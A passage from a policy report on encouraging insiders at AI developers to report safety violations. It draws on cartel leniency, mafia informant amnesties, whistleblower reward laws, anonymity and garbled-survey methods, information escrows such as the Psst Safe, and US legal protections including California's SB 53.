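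Those percentages depend on his model of how cartels form and collapse. Discoveries could also have fallen because the remaining cartels had learnt to hide better. Borrell and colleagues reject that explanation for Europe, where discoveries followed a similar pattern. They found that cartels formed after leniency became available ended sooner than those that began and ended before it, which suggests that leniency made cartels less stable. However, their data, too, contain only cartels that the authorities caught. Bigoni and colleagues also cite work by Brenner that found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme in 1996.

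The evidence that leniency exposes cartels is firmer than the evidence that it prevents them. In the European Union, a leniency application started the investigation in 60 of 89 cases up to 2014, according to Borrell and colleagues. Some of those cartels might have been discovered anyway, but it is unlikely that most would have been.

### A cartel in the laboratory

An experiment avoids the problem of hidden cartels because the researchers can see every cartel. Bigoni and colleagues ran theirs in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 with 390 participants, who played in anonymous pairs for money. In each period, the two players could first agree to discuss prices, which counted as forming a cartel. Each then chose a price from 0 to 12 and could undercut any price they had agreed on. A player could report the cartel secretly before seeing the other's price, or openly afterwards.

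Different groups played under different rules. One had no law against cartels. A second faced fines but got no discount for confessing, and a third had the leniency rules in the table above. In the fourth, a player who reported alone escaped the fine and received the 200 points that the partner paid.

| Outcome | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Leniency and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of cartel formation | 71.6% | 31.5% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
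| Rate at which members reported a cartel | n/a | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| Average price within cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

In an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, leniency cut cartel formation by more than 40% compared with fines alone, and members reported far more often. But customers would have been no better off than with no law at all, because the cartels that survived charged much more. Under leniency, a player who undercut the partner usually reported the cartel too, and the pair then almost never colluded again. The researchers think players foresaw this, which gave them a reason to keep to the agreement.

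Only the reward lowered prices substantially, towards the competitive level of 3. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same period they formed them. But cartels were no rarer with the reward than with leniency alone. Many players seem to have proposed a cartel in order to cheat their partner and collect the reward. Outside a laboratory, paying participants this generously could tempt people to start an offence so that they could report it.

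The participants were students playing for about 25 euros each, and results differed substantially between Stockholm and Rome. Earlier experiments with other rules had found that leniency lowered prices. Still, the result on cartel formation agrees with Miller's, and the result on prices is a reason not to judge a programme by how many people confess.

### Mafia members who testified

Cartels consist of rival firms, but most organisations have bosses and subordinates, so Italy's experience with the mafia is a closer parallel. Tommaso Buscetta and another informant supplied crucial evidence for a trial in Palermo in which 360 of 474 defendants were convicted. After that trial, in 1991, the Italian parliament offered full or partial amnesty to mafia members whose information led to further prosecutions or exposed corrupt officials, and set up a programme to protect them.

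*Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) measured the effect through murders, because the police learn of almost all of them. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, about half the number of other intentional murders, and had fallen to 119 by 2007, about a fifth of the number. The same rise and fall appeared in each of the four provinces with the most mafia murders, so the end of one gang war cannot explain it. Robberies and kidnappings kept increasing during the 1990s. Prosecutions for mafia association also rose much faster than prosecutions for ordinary criminal association, for which the law offered no such amnesty.

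Over a thousand members eventually cooperated, but members of some groups were much less willing than others. Of the 833 former accomplices in the protection programme at the end of 2008, only 95 came from the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, which recruits through blood relationships. Accomplices rarely talked before they were under investigation, and many top bosses never talked, even when facing several life sentences. Acconcia and colleagues also found signs that the programme worked better where the courts were more efficient. This fits the calculation for firm A, because a member who expects an acquittal has little reason to confess.

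The evidence does not prove that the amnesty caused the decline. Acconcia and colleagues acknowledge that the state may have put more resources into fighting the mafia at the same time, or that prosecutors may have pushed for the law because they had noticed mafia members falling out. They have no prosecution figures for individual provinces from before 1993. Still, general trends in Italian crime do not easily explain why mafia killings fell in several regions while other serious crimes did not.

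### Whether leniency cheapens the offence

In Acconcia and colleagues' model, a government that sets an amnesty correctly ends up with less crime, even though people may offend more readily if they know they can confess and go free. A recruit who can expect an amnesty faces a smaller punishment, so the boss can hire him for less. But the amnesty also raises the boss's risk of prison each time he gives an order, since any subordinate may turn on him, and this second effect outweighs the first.

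In the cartel table, two firms that stay silent expect to pay 40 points between them. If either confesses, they pay 200 in total, five times as much. A firm that confesses alone pays nothing, but neither can be sure of being that firm. If the authority waived both fines, the deterrent would vanish. Bigoni and colleagues warn that large fine reductions for every member could produce many leniency applications and still encourage cartels to form. This is a good reason to reserve full leniency for the first firm to confess.

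Someone who thinks it unjust in itself for a murderer or a price-fixer to escape punishment can still object to leniency. A government that offers it accepts some injustice in exchange for fewer victims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many offences leniency prevents, and the evidence on that is less certain than the evidence that it makes people talk.

### Money for witnesses

The oldest of the large American reward laws is the False Claims Act, the law behind the drug-industry lawsuits that Kesselheim and colleagues studied. Beri and Baker give the whistleblower's share as 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovers. The act covers fraud against the government, so it is particularly useful in health care, where public programmes pay for so much treatment. In their study of corporate fraud, Dyck and colleagues compared health care with industries where employees could seldom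 claim a reward, and found that employees exposed a much larger share of the frauds in health care.

Health care also differs from other industries in ways besides rewards. For instance, doctors and nurses have professional duties, and billing records may make fraud easier to prove. A 2021 study by Dey and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of money by examining differences in the financial incentives available under the act. Stronger incentives led people to file more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements.

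The SEC pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker report that its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Payments vary greatly with the agency's politics and priorities. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, reports that awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and attributes this partly to closer scrutiny of claims. An insider who reports today may wait years for a decision, and the officials who make it may view rewards differently from those in office when she came forward.

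The DOJ began its own pilot programme in 2024, combining rewards with leniency. Someone who reports corporate misconduct that the department did not know about can receive part of the assets the company forfeits, provided they took no part in the crime. The company can usually avoid prosecution if it confesses within 120 days of receiving an internal report and meets certain other conditions, even if the whistleblower reached the department first. This creates a race between the company and its employee, like the one between A and B.

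### False reports, motives and the employer

A common worry is that money will attract false reports. Paying informants only when a case succeeds removes most of the temptation to invent an accusation. However, a weak tip takes almost no effort to send, and the agency still has to read it. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips and made awards to only 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A company that expects fines whether or not it obeys the law has less reason to obey it. The remedy is careful investigation, so a government that promises rewards without funding enough investigators could do real damage.

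The higher settlement rate that Dey and colleagues found is reassuring on this point, since many baseless claims should have lowered it. But it isn't conclusive, because companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial.

If a reward were larger than the fine, an employee and the company could also collude to break the law, pay the fine and share the rest of the reward. Beri and Baker therefore say that the reward must always be smaller than the sanction. Another danger is entrapment, as with the laboratory players who formed cartels to report them. Excluding participants from rewards, as the DOJ does, prevents this but turns away useful witnesses. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

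Payment may also deter someone who would have reported out of duty, if she expects colleagues to think she did it for the money. Most of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a moral motive, so a policy that weakened moral motives could lose more reports than it gained. Money played a part in 27 per cent of their cases, and it may have been the only motive in just one, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud. These figures are weak evidence of how people respond to rewards, because only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

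Experiments are more informative. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review in which Wallmeier concludes that rewards make people more likely to report, but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. In one of the more realistic experiments, published in 2020, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo let participants report a manager's fraud, and varied the payment and whether others could express approval or disapproval. Payment increased reporting and did not substantially weaken the effect of social judgement. Rewards probably gain more reports than they lose. However, the experiments use small sums and strangers, and a researcher who depends on friends in a small industry may care more about looking mercenary.

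Employers also complain that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the government. Debevoise makes this point about the DOJ programme, which pays only for information that the department does not already have. Rewards do create this incentive, but most of the drug-industry insiders had complained inside the company first, even though the False Claims Act offered them a large reward. They may not have had the reward in mind, though, and a well-advertised programme might lead more people to go to the government first. Employers can reduce this risk by dealing with internal complaints quickly, and the DOJ's 120-day limit gives them a reason to do so.

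British authorities have reached different conclusions about rewards. By 2009, according to Bigoni and colleagues, the UK was already paying whistleblowers in cartel cases. In 2014 the country's main financial regulators rejected rewards because they had seen no evidence from the American programmes that payment increased the number or quality of reports. In 2025 the tax authority adopted a scheme, closer to the American model, that pays informants a share of the tax recovered in large cases. The regulators' doubt about numbers is now harder to maintain, because both the lawsuits and the experiments suggest that rewards increase reporting. Their doubt about quality has better support, since the SEC receives many useless tips.

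### What a share of a fine is worth at an AI developer

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill before Congress, offers informants a reward. Someone at an AI developer can already qualify for one if the misconduct also breaks another law that has a reward program. For example, an employee who could show that the company had misled investors about its safety testing might claim a reward under the SEC's rule. The SEC has made the accuracy of companies' statements about AI a priority, but by March 2026 its current leadership had brought only one AI-related fraud case, according to Debevoise.

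If California added the SEC's award percentages to SB 53, an informant would receive between $100,000 and $300,000 for a violation that drew the maximum penalty of $1 million. She would receive nothing for a single violation if the state copied the SEC's rule exactly, because sanctions must exceed $1 million to qualify for an award.

These sums are small for a senior researcher. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are exceptional, but even for a hypothetical researcher who earns $1 million a year in salary and equity, the largest award, $300,000, would replace less than four months of pay. If reporting cut her income by 8 per cent, roughly the lasting loss that Dey and colleagues found, she would lose $80,000 a year, and her losses would exceed the award in under four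 years. She might also lose equity she had not yet received.

The award is also uncertain, while many of the losses from reporting are certain. If she thinks her report has a one-in-five chance of leading to the maximum fine, a 30 per cent share has an expected value of $60,000. R therefore depends on p, so rewards give little incentive to insiders who believe that nobody will act.

The table shows how large a fine would have to be for a 30 per cent share to make up for various losses, assuming the insider suffers them whether or not the case succeeds.

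| Loss from reporting (invented) | Fine needed if success is certain | Fine needed with a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $1.7 million | $8.3 million |
| $2 million | $6.7 million | $33 million |
| $10 million | $33 million | $167 million |

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers more than 10 to 30 per cent of the fine, unless fines are large enough to make that share generous. They rely on Givati's model, in which the best reward rises with what the wrongdoer gains by breaking the law and what the whistleblower stands to lose. Both are likely to be high in AI. Under SB 53, though, a bigger share wouldn't achieve much, because even 90 per cent of the maximum fine is $900,000, less than the hypothetical researcher earns in a year.

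Bigger fines would do more, and Beri and Baker recommend fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. They advise moving gradually, because companies might use a very generous reward programme as an argument against audits. They would also consider excluding people such as auditors from rewards, since their job already gives them a reason to find wrongdoing.

Fines are also a poor source of rewards when there is no fine to share. This can happen because a developer runs a dangerous test or releases a risky model without breaking any rule, or because a report prevents a violation. Greater harm in a fraud case means more money to recover, but the most valuable safety report may be one that arrives before any harm occurs. A legislature could instead pay fixed awards from public funds for information that proves important, or guarantee the income of insiders who lose their jobs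 for reporting. The guarantee would reduce L directly and would cost money only when retaliation took place. Someone would have to decide whether the report was made in good faith and whether the dismissal was retaliation, but courts already answer similar questions in retaliation cases.

An award of $100,000 to $300,000 would still appeal to many insiders. Security staff, junior employees and contractors who label data earn far less than researchers, and they may see falsified records or ignored procedures. If California adopted a reward of this size, it should expect most of the additional reports to come from these workers, and it should make sure its investigators can judge the kind of evidence these workers have.

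### An engineer who helped to hide a test result

In another invented example, an engineer finds that a new model gives substantial help with a dangerous task. Her manager tells her to repeat the test under easier conditions and to leave the first result out of the company's published risk assessment. She complies, but some months later she wants to report this to California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53.

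Leniency on the SB 53 fine would not help an employee who took part in the wrongdoing, because the company would pay the fine. She fears that she has committed an offence herself, such as helping to deceive investors or officials, and that her evidence will be used against her. She needs a written promise of leniency for her part in the deception before she hands over any documents. An attorney general could make that promise conditional on her telling the whole truth and taking no further part in the deception.

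A promise of leniency from one authority may be of little use if another can still prosecute. FREE Policy Briefs, a series by economists, proposes a single point where people could report several offences and receive leniency for all of them. It also recommends automatic leniency from criminal penalties for individuals as well as firms. Both proposals come from work on cartels and corruption, but the engineer has the same problem, since both state and federal officials might take an interest in her conduct.

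Several colleagues probably know about the missing result, which helps the regulator. In the Italian model, people in a larger group are more willing to talk because each fears that someone else will, so the government can offer each of them less. The opposite applies when their evidence is convincing only in combination. If the engineer has the test logs and a colleague has the manager's message, the government may need both of them and should keep something to offer the second. Giving full protection to the first person and partial protection to anyone who adds new evidence would address both cases.

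The manager who gave the order should probably not qualify for leniency. American cartel rules exclude ringleaders. When Bigoni and colleagues tested this exclusion in the laboratory, it did not weaken deterrence, although cartel prices rose. In a company, the main purpose of sparing subordinates is to catch the people who instructed them, as in Italy. But a rule excluding everyone with any authority would also exclude a team leader who only passed the order on.

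All of this assumes the engineer is worried about being found out. At present she may have little reason to be, because SB 53 requires no outside audit and the original result exists only on the company's servers. Her position is similar to that of the Italian accomplices, few of whom talked until they were under investigation. An auditor's request for the raw test logs might do more to bring her forward than a more generous promise. Close friendships in the AI industry could also discourage team members from informing on each other, though presumably less than blood ties do in the 'Ndrangheta.

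Leniency could still make the engineer more willing to obey the manager in the first place, because she would know that she could confess later. Delay also matters more here than in a cartel case, because a price-fixer can repay customers years later, but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public. The state could therefore offer full leniency only to those who report before the release, and a reduced penalty to those who report after it. This would give the engineer and everyone else who knew about the wrongdoing a deadline.

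## Anonymity, confidentiality and reports that cannot be verified

The engineer who helped hide a test result could also lower her risk by keeping her name from the company. She could report anonymously, so that the recipient does not know who she is, or confidentially, so that the recipient knows but promises not to reveal her identity. Either would lower q, the chance of retaliation, if the company did not find out who she was.

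Keeping a report's contents secret is different from keeping the reporter's identity secret. A newspaper may print an anonymous letter in full, while an engineer who signs her name may give a regulator test logs that nobody else should read, because they show how to make a model help with a dangerous task. An office that offers "confidentiality" needs to explain which kind it means, because an insider may take it as a promise to protect her name when the office only intends not to publish the document.

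### When the details identify the author

Suppose eight people at an AI developer saw a test result, and one of them sends a regulator an unsigned report about it. The regulator writes to the company and repeats a figure that appeared only in the final version of the file. Access logs show that only two of the eight opened that version. A manager guessing at random now has a one-in-two chance of picking the right person, up from one in eight. He may also remember which of the two objected at the time, or he could punish both without finding out who sent the report.

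Insiders often make themselves identifiable by complaining inside the company first, as most of the drug-industry whistleblowers did. When investigators arrive, the employer then has an obvious suspect. A regulator can make the source harder to identify by requesting a whole month of test files instead of a single file, because many more people could have prompted the broader request.

Of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample, only four sought anonymity, and all four had it at first. Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, were later identified, while the source of the Panama Papers remained anonymous. *New York Times* reporters protected the fourth, Tamm, who told them they "did not have to go to jail" for him.

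Four in 30 is probably lower than the share among whistleblowers in general, because a case is less likely to become famous if nobody can name or photograph the person behind it. In the corporate fraud study, the share was 37 per cent. Beri and Baker also suspect that distress kept some people from thinking carefully about how to protect themselves.

Some insiders have good reasons to be named. If everyone knows who made a report, retaliation is easier to recognise, which may deter it. Someone who took part in the wrongdoing may want to clear their name. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and protect identities with good cybersecurity. But an office has no reason to push people to stay anonymous if they don't want to.

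### What the recipient loses

An agency that receives an unsigned letter can't ask its author which file to open or what an abbreviation means. It also can't tell whether the author worked at the company or has a grudge against it, so it may give the letter low priority. These difficulties are greater when the warning is technical, because one misunderstood term can make a serious problem look trivial.

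Two-way anonymous messaging removes some of the problems with anonymous reports. The insider writes through a platform or an email address that doesn't identify her, and returns to it to answer questions. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowing policy already included such an option. The question of how to follow up with an anonymous insider also arises for the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires and for the EU AI Office's anonymous reporting tool.

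Messaging also helps an investigator judge whether a report is credible, because the investigator can ask something that only a person with access could answer. But each answer adds details that, if the investigator uses them carelessly, can narrow the possible reporters from, say, eight people to two.

Software can confirm where a person works without a conversation and without revealing who they are. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst, a non-profit that gives legal help to insiders, to build prototypes that do this. In one version, the user sends an innocuous but unique message, such as a grocery list, from a work address, and a server checks the cryptographic signature on the email. In another, a browser extension certifies that the user's LinkedIn account lists a verified work address, without collecting a name. A third method checks that the user is connecting from the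 company's network while hiding that the connection goes to a Psst server.

These tools would stop an outsider from posing as an employee, though an employee can still be wrong or lie. Two of them rely on the employer's email or network, whereas Psst tells people who deposit information with it to avoid work devices and networks.

### Why acting on every report can silence informants

Even a regulator that never reveals a name can expose an informant by acting on what she said. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, analyse this as a game between three players. For an AI company, the players could be a regulator, a manager who is breaking the rules, and an engineer who knows about it. The manager can't see whether the engineer has reported him, but he can see whether inspectors arrive. He tells her that he will fire her if they ask about a certain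 test.

If inspectors come after every report and never otherwise, the manager can silence the engineer with this threat and never have to carry it out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too closely to the information it receives can stop people from reporting at all. The remedy is for inspectors to come sometimes when nobody has reported and to stay away sometimes when somebody has.

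The table uses invented figures. Losing her job would cost the engineer $150,000, and the manager dismisses her whenever inspectors come. Before any inspection, he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will report.

| Chance of inspection after a report | Chance of inspection without one | Expected loss that reporting adds | Manager's belief that she reported, once inspectors come |
|---|---|---|---|
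| 100% | 0% | $150,000 | 100% |
| 100% | 20% | $120,000 | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | $90,000 | 31% |

Random inspections weaken the threat because the engineer may be dismissed even if she says nothing. In the second row, that risk is 20 per cent, an expected loss of $30,000, so reporting adds only $120,000 to her expected loss. Inspections also make the threat riskier for the manager, who must now either dismiss an engineer who may well have kept quiet or let everyone see that he was bluffing.

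Ignoring some reports weakens the threat further, but it lowers p, the chance that anyone acts, and leaves some dangers in place. Extra inspections are therefore the better source of randomness for safety reports, although they cost money and take time from companies that have done nothing wrong.

SB 53 doesn't require routine audits, so a question from California's attorney general about one specific test would strongly suggest that an insider had reported it. If the state routinely asked every developer for the raw logs of a few randomly chosen tests, a request prompted by a tip would look like any other. The state would have to announce this practice, because a manager who didn't know about the random requests would still blame the engineer who sent the tip.

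### A survey with false complaints built in

The same idea works for surveys. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen a manager suppress a safety result, and 50 of them have seen it and are willing to say so. The software records every "yes" correctly but changes each "no" to a "yes" with probability 0.2, which economists call garbling.

| | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" | Total |
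|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes" | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Answered "no" | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Among 1,000 employees, the software records 240 as "yes", but only 50 of those records, or about 21 per cent, are real complaints. If a manager sees a "yes" beside someone's name in the file, the odds are almost four to one that the software put it there without a complaint.

The company can still work out the true share. If r is the share who answered "yes" and π is the chance that the software changes a "no", the recorded share is r + (1 − r)π. Rearranging gives

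r = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

which here is (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 5 per cent.

The 190 is an average, because the number of changed answers varies by chance. With 1,000 employees and a true share of 5 per cent, the estimate would usually fall between 2 and 8 per cent. If the software instead changes a fixed number of answers, such as two in every ten, the range narrows to about 4.3 to 5.7 per cent. But fixing the number gives employees less protection. In a team of ten with exactly two automatic complaints, a third recorded "yes" shows that somebody really complained.

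In an older method, which the statistician Warner proposed in 1965, respondents privately roll a die, say "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answer truthfully. But people who fear the consequences often say "no" whatever they roll, and once enough of them do so, a "yes" is incriminating again. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, therefore prefer "hard" garbling, in which the survey software garbles the answers. Respondents then have to trust whoever runs the survey to follow the announced rules.

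Their model of a victim's decision shows why this should raise reporting. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the earlier formula, a victim answers "yes" if

S + (1 − π)(G − t·K) ≥ 0

where S is the satisfaction of speaking up, G is the good that a recorded complaint does, t is the chance that the record leaks, and K is the cost of retaliation if it does. A higher π lowers K, because a leaked "yes" proves less. It also shrinks the whole bracket, because the software may record a complaint even if she answers "no", so silence protects her less. Boudreau and colleagues count any visible action by the organisation as a kind of leak, which makes some leaks inevitable even in a well-run system.

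### Garment workers in Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues tested garbling at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that employed more than 25,000 workers. They interviewed 2,245 workers from two plants by phone, outside working hours. Four-fifths of the respondents were women, and more than 90 per cent of the plants' managers were men. The researchers asked workers whether their direct supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They randomly assigned workers to have their answers recorded either as given or with garbling, which gave each "no" a 20 per cent chance of being recorded as "yes". Interviewers told the second group that at least one in every five responses would be recorded as "yes".

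| Supervisor's behaviour | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase | Chance of a second victim in a team that had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 17% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 8% |

The increases exclude the automatic complaints. The very large percentage increases for physical and sexual harassment partly reflect how few people reported either when asked directly, so the rise of four to five percentage points shows the size of the effect better. Interviewers also chatted with some workers about family and hobbies to build trust, and for others left out questions that would identify the worker's team. Neither measure significantly increased reporting.

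Reassurance may explain some of the effect, as Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge. The script for the garbled survey also told workers that the system made it safe to report an issue, and some may have believed this without understanding the mechanism. The estimates also rest on the assumption that nobody invents a complaint. The conclusion that the direct answers are too low is better supported, because workers had little to gain from falsely claiming to be victims.

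The method also depends on the people running it. In the experiment, one interviewer understood the procedure for entering garbled answers but did not follow it, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of that person's interviews.

A board or regulator could use a garbled survey to learn that about one in 20 employees at an AI developer has seen someone suppress a safety result. They could not learn from it which result was suppressed, and nobody could fairly discipline a manager based on a record with a 21 per cent chance of being a real complaint. The survey is most useful for deciding where to investigate and tracking whether a problem is growing. It also needs many respondents, because in a team of eight the noise would hide one or two real answers.

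### Escrows that wait for a second report

The last column of the Bangladesh table is also relevant to a proposal in *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012). A trusted intermediary would hold an accusation and pass it to the authorities only when a set number of others have accused the same person. The paper's main example is sexual harassment at universities, but it also applies the idea to corporate and government whistleblowing.

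An escrow addresses the disadvantage of going first. A lone accuser faces an attack on her credibility without knowing whether anyone else will support her. With an escrow, she knows the authorities will see her accusation only alongside another one. The authorities also get better evidence. Someone who comes forward after a public accusation may have copied it or reinterpreted old events because of it. When two people deposit similar accounts without knowing of each other, each account corroborates the other.

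Some deposits are never matched, so Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor make a direct complaint at any time. They warn that an escrow can lead to fewer useful complaints if people deposit accusations they would otherwise have made openly. They expect it to work best where many people now stay silent and more than one of them knows about the wrongdoing.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of witnesses matters. Suppose each witness has a 5 per cent chance of reporting directly and a 20 per cent chance of putting a report into escrow, which releases reports once it has two. Suppose also that witnesses decide independently and that nobody does both.

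| People who know | Chance that the authorities hear through direct reports | Chance that they hear through the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 19% | 18% |
| 8 | 34% | 50% |

The escrow does better with eight witnesses, but the two are about equal with four, even though people are four times as willing to use the escrow. The escrow can never release anything when only one person knows.

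Only 8 per cent of the Bangladeshi factory teams in which at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment had a second who did. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that an escrow would be unlikely to help there, and that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. Victims may be less isolated than this, because the researchers interviewed only about 40 per cent of each team and may have missed others.

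AI developers probably have both kinds of problem. Several colleagues may know that a test result is missing from a risk assessment, and an escrow could match their reports. But a security worker who alone discovers that someone has copied a model's weights needs a channel that acts on a single report. Waiting for a match also causes delay, and a match that arrives a month after a dangerous model's release may be useless. The escrow could let the depositor set a date on which it forwards her report even without a match.

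### Services open to AI staff

Psst runs an escrow for insiders called the Psst Safe, which it launched in January 2025, according to TIME. Psst gives priority to people in technology companies and US government bodies. People can use the Safe even if they know only a small part of the story or are unsure whether the conduct is illegal. They write down their concern and choose either to speak to a lawyer, normally within five days, or to hear from one only if someone else deposits related information. The first consultation is free in either case.

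The system encrypts the deposit but leaves the company's name and the area of work readable, so that Psst's legal team can look for matches. If the team finds one, lawyers decrypt the entries of people who asked to be advised if there was a match, and contact each person separately. They don't learn each other's identities unless they choose to work together. Jones (2025) explains in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that people who work together can approach a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist with a stronger story.

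Matching deposits by company and area of work can produce false matches. Two people at a large developer who both choose "AI safety" may have unrelated concerns, and a lawyer has to read both deposits to find out. Narrower categories would reduce false matches but reveal more about each deposit before anyone had agreed to talk.

People can use the Safe anonymously if they leave contact details that don't identify them, such as a new encrypted email address. Psst can't do anything with a deposit that has no contact details. Depositors who identify themselves rely on confidentiality, because Psst's legal team holds the key to the deposits, though it promises to fight any attempt to make it hand the deposits over. ASML has built a prototype that would require less trust. It splits each encrypted report into fragments on independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports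 have arrived.

GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits by 55 employees in a trial version of the Safe. That is a reasonable start for a new service, but the requests came from staff at many employers, and an escrow needs at least two deposits about the same problem to make a match. The option of speaking to a lawyer immediately may well be more useful to AI staff than matching, at least until many more of them use the Safe.

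Third Opinion is a service for insiders who don't yet know whether they have anything to report. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (December 2024) announced it as a way for staff at frontier developers to get anonymous advice from independent experts. OAISIS, now called the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), runs the service. Insiders choose the experts together with AIWI and ask them questions through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information.

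The service therefore protects the content of the concern as well as the insider's name. The engineer in the earlier example might ask whether it is ever accepted practice to repeat a dangerous-capability test under easier conditions and publish only the second result. She would not describe her company's model or attach its logs, and an expert could answer without knowing where she works. If the expert said the practice was normal and explained why, she could drop the matter without having accused anyone.

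Third Opinion addresses the worry that federal employees named most often, that they lacked sufficient proof. But if an insider asks a general question, the answer may not fit the facts she left out. If her question is very specific, an expert in the field could guess which company she means, because there are few frontier developers. Third Opinion can advise her but cannot investigate, so if the answer confirms her fears, she still has to decide whom to tell.

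## What the law protects

An insider who has decided to report can lose legal protection by choosing the wrong recipient. A protected disclosure is a report for which retaliation is unlawful because it meets a law's conditions on speaker, content and recipient. In the earlier formula, these laws lower q, because an employer that expects to lose a lawsuit has less reason to retaliate, and they lower L, because the insider can recover some of her losses. They will encourage her to report only if she can tell beforehand that her report qualifies, which is often hard at an American AI developer.

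### The conditions

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food processing, but not yet for AI. State laws and judge-made rules fill some of the gaps. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal think tank, calls the result a patchwork.

The law may not protect the engineer whose manager left a dangerous test result out of the company's published risk assessment if she reports it. Her protection depends on whether she is an employee, a former employee, a contractor or someone else's employee, whether her evidence shows a breach of law or only a danger, and whether she takes it to her boss, a regulator, a member of Congress or a newspaper. A law may cover some of these and not others, and if one condition fails, it does not protect her report, even if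 the report is true and well documented.

The law also sets a standard for what an employee believes when she reports. "Reasonable cause to believe" means that someone in her position, with the same knowledge, could fairly reach the same conclusion, even if it turns out to be wrong. "Good faith" usually requires only that she honestly believes it. California's SB 53 requires reasonable cause for protection against retaliation and good faith for access to a company's anonymous internal channel. Neither standard requires proof of wrongdoing, although many employees think they need it.

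If an insider's employer punishes her, she has to show that the punishment is connected to her report, and the law has to provide a remedy worth suing for.

### Proving why the employer acted

Few employers write down that they dismissed someone for reporting. Many American whistleblower laws therefore use the contributing-factor standard. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not one of the reasons the employer acted against her. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

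The Supreme Court considered the first step in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, where his reports were supposed to be independent. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them, and UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, and a jury found for him. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an employee has to show that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted out of ill will. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because the judge had explained too loosely what counts as contributing to the decision.

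Invented percentages can show how much the standard of proof matters, though juries don't calculate them. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that the engineer's report contributed to her dismissal, and a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She wins, because 55 per cent meets her standard of more likely than not, and 60 per cent is well short of the company's standard of clear and convincing evidence. If she instead had to prove that she would have kept her job without the report, she would lose, because the chance of that is only 40 per cent.

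When an insider reports anonymously, her employer can claim not to have known about the report. *California Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), the state's general whistleblower law, addresses this by also forbidding retaliation against someone the employer believes has made a disclosure or may make one. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no such wording, so it might not protect an employee whom managers wrongly suspected of reporting.

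### Insiders who tell only their employer

Most of the drug-industry whistleblowers tried to fix the problem inside the company first, but the law may not protect people who report only internally. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owned data centres, told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which offers double back pay. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

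After the ruling, an employee who wanted Dodd-Frank's protection had to report to the regulator before her employer retaliated. Employees who report only inside a listed company can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but it has a much shorter deadline for complaints and doesn't double their back pay. AI laws and bills avoid this problem by naming both internal and external recipients for reports.

### The laws side by side

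The table compares the main laws that could protect someone who reports a danger at an AI developer. *California SB 53* (2025) added its protections to the state's Labor Code alongside Section 1102.5. The rows for New York, Illinois and Connecticut describe general employment laws. A state's AI law can add further rights to these, as SB 53 does in California.

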